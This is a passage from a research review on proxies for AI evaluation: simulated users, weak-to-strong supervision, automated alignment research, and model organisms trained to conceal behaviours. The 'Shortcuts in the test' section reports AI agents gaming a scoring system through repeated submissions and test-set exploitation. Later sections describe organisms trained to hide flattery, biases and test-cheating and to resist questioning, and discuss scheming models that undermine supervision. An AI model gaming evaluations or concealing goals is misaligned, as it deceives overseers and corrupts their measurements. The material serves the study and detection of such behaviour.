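| Training on preferred replies | 36.6 | 37.9 | −0.1 | −6.4 |

The rank correlation was 0.94 for these six models and 0.98 when Dubois and colleagues added others they had not trained, such as GPT-4. Every method began from the same model, so ranking the scores also ranks the effects. The sizes of the effects agree less well. People thought the last two methods made the model worse, while the simulated ratings showed a small gain for one and no change for the other. Part of this disagreement could be chance, because each score has a standard error of almost 2 points and an error in the starting model's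 score affects every gain. Dubois and colleagues also skipped the human test for two methods that had done badly in development, so the study can't show whether the simulation rejected a good method.

In AlpacaFarm, agreement with human annotators on individual comparisons was a poor test of whether simulated feedback would predict the results of training. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). But models trained on human feedback improved for a while and then got worse, because they had started to exploit errors in the reward model, which learns to predict which replies people prefer. This decline did not appear with GPT-4's very consistent choices. It returned when the researchers used 13 different simulated annotators and reversed a quarter of their choices at random.

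The noisy annotators were good for comparing methods but bad for training a model to release. People preferred the PPO model trained on the noisy annotators' choices in only 43% of comparisons, slightly below the starting model's rate. The figure was 50% after training on choices from the single GPT-4 prompt and 55% after training on human choices.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure with simulated users. The researchers trained one assistant in conversations with a model told to play a user, and another with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages. The first assistant's score with its own simulated user rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people tried the assistants on writing tasks, they preferred the first assistant to the untrained one in only 50.6% of comparisons,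 and the second to the untrained one in 58.1%.

This is compatible with the high rank correlation in AlpacaFarm, because Dubois and colleagues retrained each method on human feedback before people judged it, whereas Suh and colleagues gave people the assistants trained in simulation. A developer can choose a method in simulation and then train with human data, but shouldn't expect a gain in simulation to carry over to real users without that second step.

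As in robotics, testing with a different simulator helps catch this problem. With the fine-tuned user, the first assistant scored 72.9 and the second 82.5, and people ranked them in the same order. But the untrained assistant scored 60.9, so even with the more realistic user, the first assistant showed a 12-point gain over it that people did not notice. The same AI judges supplied the training rewards and scored these conversations, so the assistant may have learned to produce what those judges score highly.

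### Average preferences and individual ones

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk to four models and rank them. They also had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's background and stated values. Averaged over all participants, the simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the humans did, and the estimated strength of preference for each model correlated with the human estimates at 0.98. Four models are too few for a matching order to be strong evidence.

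The simulated users were much worse at predicting individuals. They picked the participant's favourite model 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They did better (40.1%) when they read the participant's own conversations instead of holding new ones. They ranked the model listed first best in 44.9% of trials and the model listed last best in only 7.2%. Kirk and colleagues randomized the order, but a team that always lists its new model first could mistake this bias for an improvement.

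Giving a simulator more information about the person it simulates can help. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), which uses 909 maths tutoring and document writing conversations, simulated users with profiles of people's backgrounds and message styles reached a rank correlation of 0.7 with human ratings. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that specially trained simulators tracked human ratings better than prompted ones on the same conversations. The simulators in that test rated conversations that people had already held, which is easier than predicting how a new conversation will go.

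### Models alone, with people and with simulated people

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the public medical problems drawn from ten scenarios and asked them to identify a relevant condition and decide what to do about it. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used any source they liked. On their own, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures.

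In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) made the same three-way comparison on 396 multiple-choice questions about maths, physics and moral judgement. GPT-4o alone was 25 percentage points more accurate than a small Llama model. When people used the models, the difference was 9 points, or 5 if they had first tried the question themselves. People often left out information or asked a slightly different question. When they got a question wrong that GPT-4o alone always got right, GPT-4o had given them the correct answer in only 36% of the conversations.

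Adding a prompted simulated user made the forecast worse. Across questions, GPT-4o's accuracy alone correlated at 0.49 with the accuracy of people using it, and Llama's at 0.61. With the prompted simulated user, the correlations fell to 0.41 and 0.39, mainly because it did not make human mistakes. After Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the simulated user on people's conversations about other questions, the correlations rose to 0.63 and 0.65. A team without human data to train on might have done better to leave the simulated user out.

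### Simulated and human customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulated users, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. Four models specially trained to imitate people produced lower success rates than people did, probably because they were bad at following the task instructions.

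Seshadri and colleagues found that the direction of the error depends on the task. They chose 18 shop tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, which ranged from zero to five successes in an agent's five simulated runs. The simulated average was therefore 50%, and the average with people in the United States was 45.2%. These averages are close because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, but with only 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Some of the error on the hardest tasks is probably due to chance, since an agent that fails five times in a row may still succeed occasionally.

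The forecast was also worse for some groups of people. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34. The error is the absolute difference between simulated and human success rates, averaged over the difficulty levels.

| Participants | Error (points) | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2 |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5 |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7 |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2 |
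| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0 |

The difference in success rate between the two American dialects was statistically significant, but the differences between countries were not. The dialect difference was largest among people over 55, with success rates of 52.1% and 33.4%. A simulated user that produces a single success rate can't reveal such a difference, even if that rate is correct on average.

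Both studies held the agent fixed when they compared success rates. They show that the scores are inaccurate, but not whether simulated users would rank agents in the wrong order.

### Why simulated users are easier to serve

Simulated users give more information at once than real users do. Zhou and colleagues describe a typical simulated customer who opens with a full name, email address, order number and date, whereas a real customer might only ask for help with a return. When GPT-4o simulated the user, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. The agent therefore gets less practice at working out what the customer means.

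Simulated users are also more cooperative than people. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, while people were polite in 15% of theirs. When something goes wrong, people complain, while simulated users tend to suggest another approach. Simulated users also vary less. In Kirk and colleagues' study, their conversations were much more alike than people's, especially about emotional wellbeing. When asked to discuss something controversial, people brought up abortion and recent news, while simulated users tended to choose stock debates such as universal basic income.

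These habits change which failures a developer sees. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users. The agent was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones. The user usually caused the human failures, for example by misunderstanding something or following only part of the instructions. A team that studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's accuracy and overlook how it handles confused customers.

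Telling the user model to behave more like a person does not reliably reduce error. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the error for some groups by limiting politeness. Zhou and colleagues tested a prompt based on their own findings on 50 tasks. It made some of the model's habits more human, but the average error in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. Changing the model can matter as much as changing the prompt. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, switching the user model from Opus 4.7 to GPT 5.5 raised the average number of exchanges from 7 to 13, although the agent's success rate hardly changed.

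A simulated user that seems human may still not predict the deployment gap. In *SWE-Together* (2026), annotators who compared real and simulated coding sessions mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to chance. *VeriSim* (2026) made simulated patients communicate less clearly, which lowered one medical model's accuracy from 78.4% to 62.8%. Evaluators rated the patients' realism at 4.05 out of 5, but realism ratings can't show whether real patients would lower the model's accuracy by the same 15.6 points.

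### Checking with a small human sample

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for the broad comparison and having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases. A team could do this as follows:

1. Choose the tasks, then run new simulated conversations on them. Reusing the runs that guided the choice would count chance results as errors.
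2. Have people attempt the same tasks with the same agent. If the decision is between two agents, test both.
3. For each task, subtract the human success rate from the simulated one. Average these differences overall, by difficulty and by group of users, so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel out unnoticed.
4. Read equal numbers of failed conversations from people and simulated users, and record what went wrong and who caused it.
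5. Ask the people whether the agent solved their problem. In Zhou and colleagues' study, they said it had in 70.6% of the conversations that the software marked as failures.

Suppose three people attempt each of 42 tasks, and the agent succeeds in 64% of these 126 conversations, compared with 78% in a large simulated sample. If the conversations are independent, the 95% interval for the 14-point difference runs from about 6 to 22 points. The team can conclude that the simulated users are too easy, but it can't tell exactly how much too easy they are.

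This sample also yields about 45 human failures, as many as Seshadri and colleagues read. In their data, users caused 62% of the human failures and 40% of the simulated ones, and the 95% interval for that difference is about 2 to 42 percentage points. A sample of this size can therefore detect only large differences in the kinds of failure. To make claims about a particular group, such as older customers, a team needs a similar number of conversations from that group alone.

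## Using a weak model in place of human supervisors

Simulated annotators represent people who can judge a system's work. The weak-to-strong setup represents a harder case, where people supervise an AI that knows more than they do and so give it some wrong labels.

### How the setup works

In the experiment that Burns and colleagues designed, the small model that stands for people is the supervisor, and the large model that learns from its labels is the student. A copy of the large model trained on correct labels sets the ceiling. The researchers test all three models on questions with known answers and calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR):

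PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. The surrogate gap is the remaining 5 points. A student that copied its supervisor exactly, including its mistakes, would have a PGR of 0, and one that did worse would have a negative PGR.

A student can beat its supervisor because it learned a great deal in pretraining, when it read huge amounts of text. The labels may only need to show it which task to do. If the student can't easily learn a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes, it will tend to give the right answer instead of repeating them.

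PGR is sensitive to errors in all three scores. If careless training lowered the ceiling in the example from 80% to 76%, the PGR would rise to 0.94 even though the student had not improved. A 1-point error in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.05 when the supervisor and ceiling are 20 points apart, but by 0.25 when they are 4 points apart. Anyone who reports a PGR should therefore also report the three scores.

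### What the first experiments found

In 2023, Burns and colleagues ran the experiment with models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Change that helped |
|---|---|---|
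| Language datasets | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confident answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to about 0.4 when the models were closer in size | Training a series of models, each supervising a slightly larger one |
| ChatGPT reward models | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | First training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without the ratings |

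Students almost always beat their supervisors, but no method for improving their results worked on every task. Results were weakest on reward modeling, the task closest to how companies train chatbots to behave well. With a given supervisor, larger students had higher PGRs on the language datasets but lower ones in chess, so a trend from one task is a poor guide to how a much larger model would do on another.

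The effect of rewarding confidence depends on scale. This method adds a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's own predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. A team that could test only small models might have rejected the method that worked best for large ones.

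EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later repeated the experiment with open models, using a 0.5-billion-parameter model to supervise an 8-billion-parameter one. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that could show a difference. Rewarding confidence helped on 16 of them, but the average gain was not statistically significant, and no other change helped consistently. The basic effect is therefore well established, but which method works best depends on the models and tasks.

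Many students in the original experiments improved at first and then got worse as they learned their supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 0.15 on the language datasets. Finding that moment requires correct labels, which developers won't have for work that people can't check.

### How a small model differs from a human supervisor

Burns and colleagues describe two ways in which their setup may be too easy. The first is that future models may imitate human errors more readily than today's students imitate a small model's errors. A model trained on human writing gets a lot of practice at predicting what people will say, while the students in the experiments had no such practice at predicting small models. If human supervisors regularly miss a certain kind of bug, a model may learn to write code that they would approve instead of code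 that works. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, but that trend might not continue with human supervisors.

The second difference is that today's pretraining data already contain human-level answers. GPT-4's pretraining data probably included many science questions like those in the tests, so the labels only had to bring out what it had already learned from people. An AI that surpasses people would have knowledge that nobody had written down, which may be harder to bring out. As a partial check, the researchers used an old image classifier to supervise a newer vision model pretrained without labels. The newer model still clearly beat its supervisor, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on having answers in the pretraining data.

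The original setup also trains the supervisor on the same kind of data it later labels, but human experts sometimes have to judge unfamiliar cases, such as scans from a new type of machine. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained supervisors on ordinary photographs and had them label corrupted ones. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 types of corruption. A positive PGR on familiar data therefore doesn't guarantee that the student will outperform its supervisor when the supervisor labels unfamiliar data.

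The usual test questions are convenient in other ways, according to *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). The standard datasets have roughly equal numbers of true and false statements, every question has an answer, and truth is the most noticeable difference between the statements. Canavan and colleagues built datasets without these advantages, such as one in which 99% of the computer commands were harmless. They tested related methods that use no labels for the hard task. Some train a model on easy questions with known answers, and others look for answers that are consistent with one another. No method did well reliably. When the task was to identify factually correct political statements, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

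Few papers directly compare weak models with people, but *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) does so for the supervisor's role. Judges answered questions about a text they could not read, either with no help, after reading one expert model's arguments for a single answer (consultancy), or after reading a debate between two expert models that defended different answers. The table shows how often they chose correctly.

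| Help | Model judges (%) | Human judges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |

The model judges ranked the three conditions in the same order as the people did, although with only three conditions that could be luck. Debate improved accuracy by 28 points for both groups. But consultancy improved the people's accuracy by 18 points and the model judges' by only 6, so a developer who tested it only on models would have thought it hardly worth using. The experiment did not train a student on the judges' answers, so it can't show whether PGR would be similar for model and human judges.

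### Does the setup represent scalable oversight?

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't reliably check. They also use it for a group of methods, such as debate, that try to make the supervisor stronger. This double meaning has caused some confusion about weak-to-strong experiments. In the first sense, the experiments are a small-scale model of scalable oversight, and researchers can use them to test any proposed solution. In the second sense, training a strong model on weak labels is an alternative to scalable oversight.

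In *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Ansh takes the second view of the terms but argues that researchers should treat the two approaches as one line of work. Scalable oversight strengthens the supervisor, while weak-to-strong generalization makes better use of a weak supervisor's labels, so a team could combine them and should compare them on the same tasks. Burns and colleagues also say their setup can be used to compare the two. This seems right, and it means a high PGR is no reason to prefer training on weak labels until someone has tried debate or a similar method with the same supervisor.

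A more serious disagreement is over whether the strong model would cooperate. The students in these experiments have no reason to hide what they know. Ansh also considers a scheming model, which deliberately undermines its supervision, and sees no clear way to become confident that weak-to-strong methods would work on one. One possible test is to have an opposing team train the strong model to defeat the method. But some methods read the model's internal activity, and the opposing team could alter that activity in ways that a real scheming model might not manage, so the test could reject methods that would work.

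Ansh also proposes a different surrogate, which replaces the task instead of the supervisor. Some fields, perhaps including the design of secure cryptography, may be as hard as AI safety research but easier to check. Developers could test a supervision method there on the same AI they plan to deploy, which avoids extrapolating from a small model to a large one. They would still have to extrapolate from that field to safety research, and a scheming model might behave well only where people can check its work.

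The weak-to-strong setup is therefore a reasonable surrogate for honest mistakes in supervision, but it provides little evidence about a model that tries to exploit them.

### From small models to Claude Sonnet 4

In 2026, several methods closed nearly the whole gap on small or mid-sized problems. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a network to predict which of the supervisor's labels are correct, then discards the rest. On tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, training on the remaining labels worked as well as training on correct labels, and sometimes better. However, the network makes its predictions from the supervisor's internal activity, which developers can read in a model but not in a person. The method may be useful when one AI supervises another, but its PGR can't be used to forecast results with human supervisors.

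The best evidence on whether such methods carry over to a real product comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study that Wen, Qiu and colleagues published in April 2026. They had AI agents search for better ways to train a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters under the supervision of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their results, reaching 0.97 after five days and about $18,000.

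The researchers applied two of the agents' ideas to mathematics and code, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to change the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best idea reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code, where the untrained student's own answers, on which it relied heavily, were much less accurate. The best idea's score on code was still about twice that of the best method the researchers had tuned by hand, so the search had found a method that generalized beyond one dataset.

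Wen and colleagues also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's production training system and a different set of human preferences. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The technical report identifies the idea as EM posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' "most effective method", so a reader of the summary, or of press reports based on it, would think that the 0.97 method had failed. Wen and colleagues report no production test of the 0.97 method.

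EM posterior tries to correct the supervisor's labels before the student learns from them:

1. Ask the untrained strong model to choose between the two replies, using several wordings and both orders, and measure how strongly it prefers one.
2. Estimate how often the supervisor is wrong on comparisons of this kind.
3. Combine the two by Bayes' rule to get the probability that each reply is the better one.
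4. Train the student on these probabilities, use its predictions to improve the estimates, and repeat.

In a hypothetical example, the supervisor picks reply A and is right on 70% of similar comparisons, while the strong model assigns reply B an 80% probability of being better. The combined probability for A is (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), or 37%, so the method favours B. If the strong model assigns B only a 52% probability, the combined probability for A is 68% and the supervisor's choice stands.

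Wen and colleagues think this is roughly what went wrong. On the production data, Sonnet 4's preferences before this training were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they questioned the model badly, because they made it answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Their explanation is plausible, but they have not tested it.

This result is weak evidence that the method can't work on large models, since it covers one idea and the model, the data and the training system all changed at once. It still matters because researchers have so rarely measured an effect on both a surrogate and a production model. In Schultzberg's terms, EM posterior provides one data point, with a large gain on the surrogate and no detectable gain on the production model.

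The surrogate can also underestimate how well a method will work. Most of the agents' ideas that used reinforcement learning, or that put examples in the prompt instead of retraining the model, failed on the small models. Wen and colleagues think some of these ideas might work on more capable models.

### Shortcuts in the test

The agents also found ways to raise the PGR without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor and told the student to choose that answer. On the coding task, agents wrote tests and ran the solutions to see which ones worked. They also worked out which solutions had come from the same AI model and which models were usually right.

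Others exploited the scoring system. The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. An agent could change one prediction, resubmit, and tell from the new score whether the change was right. Some agents also trained the same model from many random starting points, kept the one that scored best on the test, and used it to train the next model. Submission limits stopped this only when they were as strict as around 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

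None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, and the researchers used the chat task for the main search because it was harder to exploit. But the agents' repeated submissions still made the chat test set part of the search, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence for the method, because the researchers applied the method to those tasks after the search had ended.

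Unfamiliar test questions were not enough to expose the shortcuts. For mathematics and code, the researchers included a second test set with harder questions or questions from another source. Methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on this set, because it contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend searching for methods on several kinds of task and then testing the best one on entirely new datasets.

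### Searching on the larger model itself

Anthropic's next study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), includes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This avoided carrying a method from a small model to a large one. The early version had received some initial safety training but not most of what Anthropic gives a model before release. Sonnet 5 had to create training data that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with harmful requests.

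The measure was the share of the safety gap closed, where the gap is the distance from the untrained model's score to a perfect score. This measure resembles PGR, but its upper end is a perfect score instead of the score of a model trained on correct labels. The scores came from Petri, an automated audit in which an AI model invents situations that might lead the tested model to misbehave, and a judge model grades the conversations.

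In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72%. The researchers rejected any solution that made the model refuse more harmless requests or recognize more often that it was being tested, since either could improve the audit score without making the model safer in use.

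This result is much better than the half-point gain on Sonnet 4, but the two experiments tested different things. Sonnet 5 could revise its approach after seeing audit scores on Opus 4.8, whereas EM posterior came from a search on other models. The training data came from templates and public datasets, so the experiment did not test whether a strong model can learn from a weaker one's flawed labels. The tested model was nearly the real one, but the audit still stood in for real users, and Anthropic cautions that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment. Because Sonnet 5 searched for a high audit score, the 65% may also overstate how close its solution came to the released model in ordinary use.

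In a separate part of the study, Chen and colleagues tested whether fixes found on small models carry over to larger ones. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for fixes to each of ten failures on open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers then repeated the chosen training method on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, moving from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to a 9-billion-parameter one, for example. All ten fixes kept their gains on a benchmark the agents had never seen, even though some of the larger models came from a different family. This is encouraging, but the largest model had only 14 billion parameters, and the researchers don't report trying any of these fixes on Opus 4.8.

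The variety of tests used in the search made a large difference. In one run, agents tried to reduce prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. They could see their score on only one benchmark. Their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but of two others, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. The main searches used three to five benchmarks, or distinct parts of benchmarks, for each failure. They scored methods by the geometric mean of the results, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them.

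For two failures, Chen and colleagues also checked how well the search score predicted the audit score, on which lower is safer. They ranked the methods that had improved the search score and audited one from the bottom, one from the lowest tenth, one from the middle and the winner.

| Method's position in the search | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
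| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The search score separated poor methods from good ones, but the winner was hardly different from a method in the middle. Four methods per failure are too few to show whether the benefit levels off. A team with several good candidates from a search on small models should still try more than one on the larger model, because the order of the top few may be mostly noise.

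The researchers could test transfer to Opus 4.8 directly and fairly simply by applying the ten small-model fixes to the same early version that Sonnet 5 worked on and running the same audit. If they included some fixes from the middle and bottom of each search, they could also see whether the size of a fix's gain on a small model predicts its gain on a large one.

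## Training models to misbehave as stand-ins for misaligned ones

No model in the weak-to-strong setup conceals anything from its supervisor. To test whether a detection tool would catch a model that does, researchers use model organisms, which are models trained to hide something the researchers already know. They also use model organisms to study how misbehaviour arises, and in those studies an experimental training run is the surrogate for a company's real one.

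### Severe organisms and realistic ones

When *Model Organisms of Misalignment* appeared in 2023, researchers had no strong evidence about the failure that worried them most, in which a model behaves well during training so that people will release it, then pursues other goals. The post proposes starting with deception that researchers have built in or can confirm by other means, such as reading a private scratchpad where the model reasons before it answers.

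To study causes, researchers would vary the training, for example how often it rewards the wrong behaviour, and record when the failure appears. The post sorts the results by realism:

1. The model misbehaves after researchers explicitly train or prompt it to.
2. It misbehaves in a training setup that makes the failure especially likely.
3. It misbehaves after ordinary training.
4. It misbehaves even though developers designed the training to prevent it.

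Explicitly training a model to misbehave shows only that the behaviour is possible. To learn how likely it is, researchers have to see it arise in ordinary training or despite training meant to prevent it.

A model organism's artificial origin may be acceptable for testing a detection tool if the finished model is a fair test. Arcadia Alignment's research note *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) distinguishes an organism's severity, meaning how strongly and reliably it misbehaves, from its realism. Severe organisms suit tests of safety techniques, and realistic ones suit research into what causes misbehavior. Francis Rhys Ward's *Three types of model organism* (2026) calls organisms "worst-case" when researchers make them as difficult as possible. A tool that works on a worst-case organism should also work on a real misaligned model.

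That argument requires the organism to be harder to catch than the real model. One commenter called this a mere hope, and Ward replied that researchers need good reason to believe it. If the organism is harder to catch, a tool's success on it is reassuring, but a failure is inconclusive. If the organism is easier to catch, a tool that fails on it is probably useless, and one that succeeds may still fail on a real misaligned model. The post *on model organisms 1* (2026) compares planted-behaviour models to mice bred to develop cancer, whose tumours may differ from human ones in ways that affect treatment.

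### How AuditBench tests detection tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares tools for finding hidden behaviour, using 56 model organisms trained for the purpose. Each is a version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. The 14 hidden behaviours include flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

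For each behaviour, the researchers trained some organisms on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

At this stage, many organisms described their hidden behaviour when asked, which would make them poor stand-ins for a model that conceals something. The researchers therefore collected these confessions and had another model rewrite them without the revealing parts. They trained half the organisms to imitate the rewritten replies. They trained the other half with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from good and bad examples, using the original confessions as the bad ones. KTO reduced confessions more. Two ways of planting the behaviour and two ways of suppressing confessions give four organisms per behaviour, 56 in total.

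The auditor is an AI agent that chats with an organism and may use one additional tool. It then submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeds if a judge model accepts any of them. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for every combination of organism and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, another model writes many fragments of plain text, the organism continues them without the usual chat format, and the agent sees the results. Most of the improvement came from organisms trained on documents, where success reached 86.6% with imitation training and 82.6% with KTO. For organisms trained on demonstrations and KTO, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 tools lowered the agent's success rate.

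White-box tools, which read or change a model's internal activity, helped audits of some organisms and hurt audits of others. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on organisms trained on documents and then on rewritten confessions, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on the harder KTO organisms. A team that tested only the easier organisms would have adopted tools that made its audits of the harder ones worse. Effect agreement therefore fails between two surrogates, before anyone has tested a naturally misaligned model. Sheshadri and colleagues sensibly recommend testing tools on many kinds of organism, since nobody knows which kind future models will resemble.

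Even a deliberate copy of a model organism can give different results. Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong, and to conceal why. Two tricks for getting past the concealment, one of which was to have the model write the user's next message, revealed something relevant in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents but changed the later training. After they trained the copy to resist questioning, both tricks failed almost completely.

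AuditBench also shows that a tool can produce useful evidence without helping the auditor. One organism cheats on programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into labelled features, pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity, sometimes misled the agent. It was meant to make organisms more honest, but it often made them admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on those. Audits with honesty steering succeeded only 22.3% of the time. How informative a tool's output looks is therefore only a surrogate for how much the tool helps in an audit.

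### Traces of narrow training

Researchers make most model organisms through narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on data about one topic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this training makes the topic easy to detect even when the model processes unrelated text.

Their method compares activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let h_j be the activations at token j, halfway through the model's layers. The method has four steps:

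1. Run the original model and the organism on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text.
2. For each of the first five tokens, calculate the average difference, δ_j = average of [h_j(organism) − h_j(original)].
3. Translate δ_j into the words it most favours.
4. Add a magnified copy of δ_j to the organism's activations while it answers unrelated questions, and read the answers.

One model organism had learned false facts about baking cakes. The translated words included "culinary", and when the researchers added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cake-baking methods. Another model organism had acquired a preference for cats by training on lists of numbers. When asked for the same joke, it wrote about cat coffee.

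Minder and colleagues gave these activation results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 organisms had learned. When the agent could also ask the models five questions, it identified at least the broad topic for 91% of organisms. When it could ask none, it did so for 82%. The best agent without the activation results reached 39%, even with 50 questions.

A likely reason is that the training examples all share a topic, so the model can predict them better by representing that topic all the time. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of each organism's activations along δ_j with the original model's. The organisms got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of the three models also got better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the constant signal is a form of overfitting. The third got slightly worse, but its activations had changed so much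 that almost any such replacement disrupted it.

The broad training that turns a model into a chatbot left few or no traces. A tool that does well by detecting these traces may therefore fail on a model that learned to misbehave during broad training. Minder and colleagues suggest diluting the training data with unrelated documents. Adding one for every ten relevant documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never rose above the level for naming the broad topic. But dilution also made some models learn the false facts less well.

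Narrow training is sometimes realistic. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, point out that companies let customers fine-tune models on small specialized datasets, so a tool for checking those models should be tested on narrowly trained model organisms. They also think a scheming model's tendencies might show up in unrelated contexts, as planted behaviours do. That is possible, but a team that relies on it is assuming that a real scheming model will share this convenient weakness of the surrogate.

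### One quirk, seven training methods

AuditBench's four versions of a behaviour may differ in how strongly they show it, and a stronger behaviour is easier to find. Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026). They chose three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They trained 61 organisms from two small open models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, and adjusted the training until organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often when the subject came up. Nearly all had rates within 6 percentage points of the reference organism's.

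Six of the seven training methods start with a finished chatbot. Szablewski and colleagues trained it on demonstrations, on documents, or by direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to make the model more likely to write the preferred one. They used each of these three with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method, integrated DPO, is more realistic because it imitates a quirk that enters by accident during a company's normal training. The makers of OLMo have published all their training data, so the researchers could rerun the original DPO stage with the quirk worked into part of its data.

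They also trained 96 student models on replies written by an organism or by a model prompted to show the quirk. Student and teacher always came from different model families, because a model can pick up hidden traits from the output of a closely related model.

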